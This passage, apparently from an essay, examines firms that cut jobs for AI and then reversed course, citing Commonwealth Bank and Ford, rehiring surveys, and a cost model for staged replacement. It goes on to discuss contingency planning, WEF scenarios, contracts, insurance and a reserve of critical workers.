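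The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts about cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five full-time staff work about 1,700 hours a week, so the drop in calls would free that much time only if each call took around 50 minutes. Weeks after announcing the cuts, the bank withdrew them and apologised. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant. The workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or still take redundancy.

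The bank has since cut other jobs, including more than 1,000 in 2026 by September, by the union's count, despite a record annual profit of 11 billion Australian dollars, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 people whose roles it cut that year had moved to other jobs there. It has also started a 90 million Australian dollar programme to prepare staff for work with AI, and the union is bargaining for a better redundancy process.

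Ford had a quality-control problem, and by mid-2024 recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year. In June 2026 the company said it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had "mistakenly" expected that simply giving AI its design requirements would produce good products (Motor1). The engineers train junior staff, reprogram the AI tools and run weekly reviews to find faults before a design reaches the factory (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality by J.D. Power, a market research firm. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, says lower warranty and recall costs have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

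The 350 people Ford brought in include engineers from its suppliers as well as former employees, although some reports describe them all as workers Ford had replaced with AI and then rehired. Ford also changed more than its staffing, so its better ranking is not due to the engineers alone. It kept the AI, and more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants still check parts on the assembly line and alert a worker when something looks wrong.

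All three firms used tools from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since, so these cases are weak evidence about which jobs current models can do. They are more useful for understanding how firms make decisions about AI. Klarna judged its system mainly by cost and Commonwealth Bank by a claimed fall in calls, while Ford neglected what its older engineers knew.

### How many employers regret cutting staff for AI

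Nobody knows how often such reversals happen, as Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts…*. Several surveys suggest they are very common, but the companies behind those surveys sell services to employers.

Careerminds, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work, polled 600 human resources professionals at organisations that had made layoffs in the previous year. *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (Tilo) reports that, among organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, 32.7 per cent had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 35.6 per cent for more than half. *The AI Boomerang* (Barrientos) reports that a third of employers had spent more on restaffing than the AI had saved.

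SHL, which sells tests for selecting staff, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, published in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of respondents, and 19.1 per cent of the Americans, said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them back. Taken literally, the American figure would mean about 31 million people, but American employers blamed AI for only about 200,000 announced job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025 and 2026 combined. Announcements miss many cuts, yet a gap this large suggests that many respondents meant something milder than dismissal, such as AI taking over part of their work.

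Personnel records give a much lower figure. Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3 per cent of people laid off for any reason later returned to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). Visier's measure leaves out jobs that firms refilled with somebody else, which Careerminds may have counted. Firms may therefore refill jobs fairly often even though few of the people they lay off return.

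### Replacing 100 people at once, or keeping 40

A hypothetical firm has 100 staff who each cost $60,000 a year, or $6 million in total. An AI system that costs $1 million could do their work. The firm can dismiss everyone now, or keep 40 people for a year while it finds out how well the system performs.

| Choice | If the AI works | If the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all 100 at once | Saves $5 million | Loses $9 million |
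| Keep 40 for a year | Saves $2.6 million | Loses $2 million |
| Do not replace anyone | 0 | 0 |

Keeping 40 people costs $2.4 million in wages. If the system fails with nobody left, the firm loses $14 million to customer departures, refunds, contractors and recruitment, which turns a saving of $5 million into a loss of $9 million. With 40 people there to catch errors and take over urgent cases, the damage is $4.6 million. Keeping them is therefore a form of insurance that saves $9.4 million if the AI fails.

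If *p* is the chance of failure, the average results in millions of dollars are:

- replacing everyone: 5 − 14*p*
- keeping 40: 2.6 − 4.6*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 2.4 divided by 9.4, or about 26 per cent. Above that, keeping 40 people is better, and once the chance of failure passes about 57 per cent, the firm does best by replacing no one. If the AI works, the firm can move or release the 40 after a year and then save the full $5 million a year, so it bears the cost of keeping them for only one year.

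The break-even point depends heavily on how much a failure would cost. If rivals were trying to rehire the same people and the loss from replacing everyone rose to $12 million, keeping 40 would be better once the chance of failure reached about 19 per cent. If the loss were only $6 million, the break-even point would rise to about 38 per cent. A firm with $5 million in the bank should be more careful than these averages suggest, because a $9 million loss could close it.

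The calculation leaves out people outside the firm. In a benefits office or a hospital, failure would also hurt the public, so keeping staff makes sense even at a lower risk of failure. Keeping 40 of the 100 people for a year also means that only 60 look for work at first, which matters in a town with few vacancies.

### What to put in the plan

A firm's contingency plan, like a government's, needs to include money for each step and a measured condition for starting or stopping it. The first part is to replace staff in stages. The firm might let the AI handle 10 per cent of cases, then 40 per cent, then all of them. Before each step, the AI's error rate on difficult cases would have to be no higher than the staff's for three months, and someone with no stake in the project would have to approve the result. The firm would budget for savings only from steps the AI had passed. The World Economic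 Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) similarly advises firms to begin with small experiments on low-risk work and expand them carefully.

The firm also needs a way to work without the AI, and staff need to practise it. If 100 people used to handle 2,000 cases a day and 40 remain, those 40 can handle about 800 without the AI, so the firm has to decide beforehand which cases cannot wait. A five-day outage would leave a backlog of 6,000 cases, and the firm also needs a plan for clearing it. Every few months, it could switch the AI off for a day in one department and count how many cases the staff finish. This would also show whether the old software still runs and whether anyone has permission to approve a payment by hand.

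The firm can include dismissed staff in its fallback plan if it agrees terms with them before they leave. Paying the other 60 people a tenth of their old salary to remain available for a year would cost $360,000. Without such a deal, the firm would have to bargain with them during a crisis. Of the workers SHL asked about returning, 51 per cent would want a substantial pay rise, 42 per cent would want assurances about their future and 40 per cent would want openness about how AI would affect their job, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Eight per cent would refuse to return.

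Redeployment also works better if a firm decides on it before cutting jobs. A firm of 1,000 people that loses 15 per cent of its staff each year through ordinary turnover has 150 jobs to fill, and it can hold some of them for people whose work it expects to automate. But if it fills all 150 this way, it hires no young people, and AI has already reduced hiring of young Americans in exposed occupations. The plan should therefore reserve a fixed number of posts for newcomers.

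Those posts protect the firm as well as its applicants. Suppose it has 100 experts, five of whom leave each year, and half of its juniors leave before becoming experts. It needs to hire ten juniors a year to keep 100 experts. If it stopped hiring juniors for three years, it would eventually be 15 experts short. The shortage would appear only when the missing juniors would have become experts, and by then the managers who stopped the hiring may have moved on. Deloitte, a consultancy, warns that people develop judgement and complex problem-solving through repeated challenging work with feedback, and that AI is removing the junior tasks that used to provide it.

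Keeping juniors on the payroll is not enough if the AI does all their work. A firm could have them decide some cases before they see the AI's answer, then discuss the differences with a senior colleague. Ford's veterans now train younger engineers as part of their job. IBM has automated much of its human resources work, where an AI agent answers 94 per cent of queries. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how the firm is nevertheless tripling its graduate hiring. IBM also sells AI to other firms, so its example may be partly advertising, but the hiring costs it money.

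Early notice is the cheapest part of the plan. Commonwealth Bank's staff knew that their workloads were rising while its managers were counting fewer calls. If the bank had shown them its figures before announcing the cuts, it might have avoided the mistake. Layoff laws require notice only shortly before large cuts, but a firm could tell its workers and the local employment office when a trial begins, what result would lead to job losses and how many jobs would go. The main risk is that the best people leave early. The firm could pay each of the 40 workers a bonus of a tenth of their salary to stay for the year. That would cost $240,000 in total and raise the break-even chance of failure only from 26 to 28 per cent.

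### Testing the plan against the World Economic Forum's scenarios

The World Economic Forum worked with company strategists and other experts to build four scenarios for 2030. They differ in whether AI advances very fast or gradually, and in whether many or few workers have the skills to use it. The Forum did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI progress | Workers with AI skills | What employers would face |
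|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Very fast | Many | Huge productivity gains; many old jobs gone; AI systems that are hard to control |
| The Age of Displacement | Very fast | Few | Mass job losses; shortages in critical roles; outages that spread through the economy |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Gradual | Many | People working with AI; tight finance after an AI investment bust |
| Stalled Progress | Gradual | Few | Patchy gains from unreliable AI; too much money already committed to it |

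Staged replacement has the largest downside in Supercharged Progress, where a firm that waits a year gives up large gains. It helps most in Stalled Progress, where the AI that firms bought often disappoints. Rehearsing work without AI matters most in the Age of Displacement, where outages and political restrictions can cut off access to AI. In the Co-Pilot Economy, firms still need people who understand the work, so juniors hired now would be valuable. A firm that took all these measures would be overprepared in at least one scenario but would avoid the worst result in each.

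The Forum recommends nine "no-regret" strategies to employers. They include starting small, matching staffing plans to technology plans, improving data, anticipating talent shortages and working with partners such as universities. Most are sensible, but investing in workflows run by AI agents may not belong on the list, because overcommitting to AI is one of the main risks in Stalled Progress.

The list also leaves out some of the best protection against failure. The Forum suggests using several AI suppliers only in its Age of Displacement scenario, and building financial reserves only in Stalled Progress. A firm does not know which scenario will happen, so it needs both. The Forum also wants older workers to learn from younger ones, who tend to know AI better. That can help with new tools, but Ford needed its older engineers to teach the younger ones what the AI had missed.

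### Why competition discourages caution

Caution can be the better choice on average and still look like a mistake. Suppose ten firms each face the choice above, with a 30 per cent chance that the AI fails. If all ten replace everyone, about seven save $5 million and three lose $9 million, an average gain of $0.8 million. If each keeps 40 people instead, the average gain is $1.2 million. But a cautious firm among them would see seven rivals report nearly twice its savings that year, and some of those rivals would use the money to cut prices.

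Investors and the way managers are paid add to the pressure. The savings appear in this year's accounts, while the loss from a failure or a shortage of experts may come after the responsible manager has left. In October 2026 National Australia Bank, a rival of Commonwealth Bank, announced that it would cut up to 2,500 jobs by mid-2027 and put the savings into technology and efficiency, according to International Business Times' *National Australia Bank Announces 2,500 Job Cuts in Workforce Simplification Push* (2026). A bank whose competitors have announced such cuts will find it harder to tell shareholders that it wants to wait for test results.

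Firms also have less reason to train juniors because rivals can hire them afterwards. Suppose a junior costs $100,000 more than they produce over three years, then brings $200,000 of value above their pay. If there is a 40 per cent chance that they stay, the firm expects to get back $80,000, a loss of $20,000. The industry would still gain, because the junior brings the same $200,000 whichever firm employs them. AI worsens this problem by doing the simple work that used to cover part of the cost of training.

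### What contracts, regulators and insurers could change

Contracts can move some of the risk to the AI supplier. A firm can ask for a cap on price rises, notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a model, copies of its own data and records, and payment that depends on tested results. In the example, getting the fee back would only reduce the firm's loss from $9 million to $8 million, because most of the damage comes from lost customers and missing staff. To cover more of the loss, the supplier would have to accept liability for more than its fee, which few suppliers will do for a small customer. A large buyer such as a government has more bargaining power and could refuse to contract out a service unless the contractor keeps enough trained people to run it by hand.

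Regulators can keep cautious firms from being at a disadvantage by applying the same rule to every competitor. Since January 2025 the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for the technology suppliers behind their critical functions. A firm can comply by planning a move to another supplier, so the rule does not guarantee that the firm keeps staff who can do the work without AI. A regulator could add a test that requires firms to run an essential service without AI for a day, at a reduced level agreed in advance. The test would suit banks, hospitals and power companies, whose failures harm many people outside the firm, but for an online shop it would cost more than it was worth.

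Insurance could make firms pay now for the risk of a later AI failure. If the chance of failure is 30 per cent, covering the $14 million of damage to a firm that had dismissed everyone would cost at least $4.2 million on average. Covering the $4.6 million of damage to a firm that had kept 40 people would cost about $1.4 million. The $2.8 million difference is more than the $2.4 million it costs to keep them, so the lower premium alone would give the firm a reason to do so. But insurers need records of past failures to set premiums, and few firms publish theirs. Insurers also risk heavy losses if one faulty model causes hundreds of claims at once. Regulators could help by requiring firms in critical sectors to report serious AI failures confidentially, as airlines report near misses.

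### A reserve of critical workers

Society needs some skills even when no single firm has a reason to keep them. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that students may not spend years and thousands of dollars learning a trade that AI is expected to take over, and that employers and governments may stop training people if they expect permanent automation soon. Either response could leave a country short of essential workers, even if the forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong.

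Price bases this warning on COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many government systems still use. Introductory courses rarely teach it, so fewer people now know it. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments running. Price wants state and federal governments to support a kind of reserve force for essential occupations by funding training and helping to preserve knowledge and maintain skills.

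Such a reserve could be cheap compared with the damage it prevents. Paying 20,000 people $10,000 a year each to practise regularly and remain on call would cost $200 million, less than a twentieth of one week's unemployment benefits in the earlier example of 10 per cent unemployment. Choosing which skills to include is harder, because every profession would claim to be critical. Firms might also dismiss their own experts if they expected the state to lend them some. A government could limit the reserve to work whose interruption would endanger people within days, such as running water systems, and charge firms in those sectors for it.

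A reserve could also do harm. The states needed retired COBOL programmers partly because they had not replaced their old systems, and having the programmers on call could have made it easier to delay again. A reserve for AI failures should give a firm time to repair or replace a system by a set deadline.

The programmers who returned in 2020 had learned COBOL in ordinary jobs decades earlier. If employers stop hiring juniors in an occupation now, there will be no retired experts to call on in 2050, so the reserve would also have to pay for entry-level jobs.
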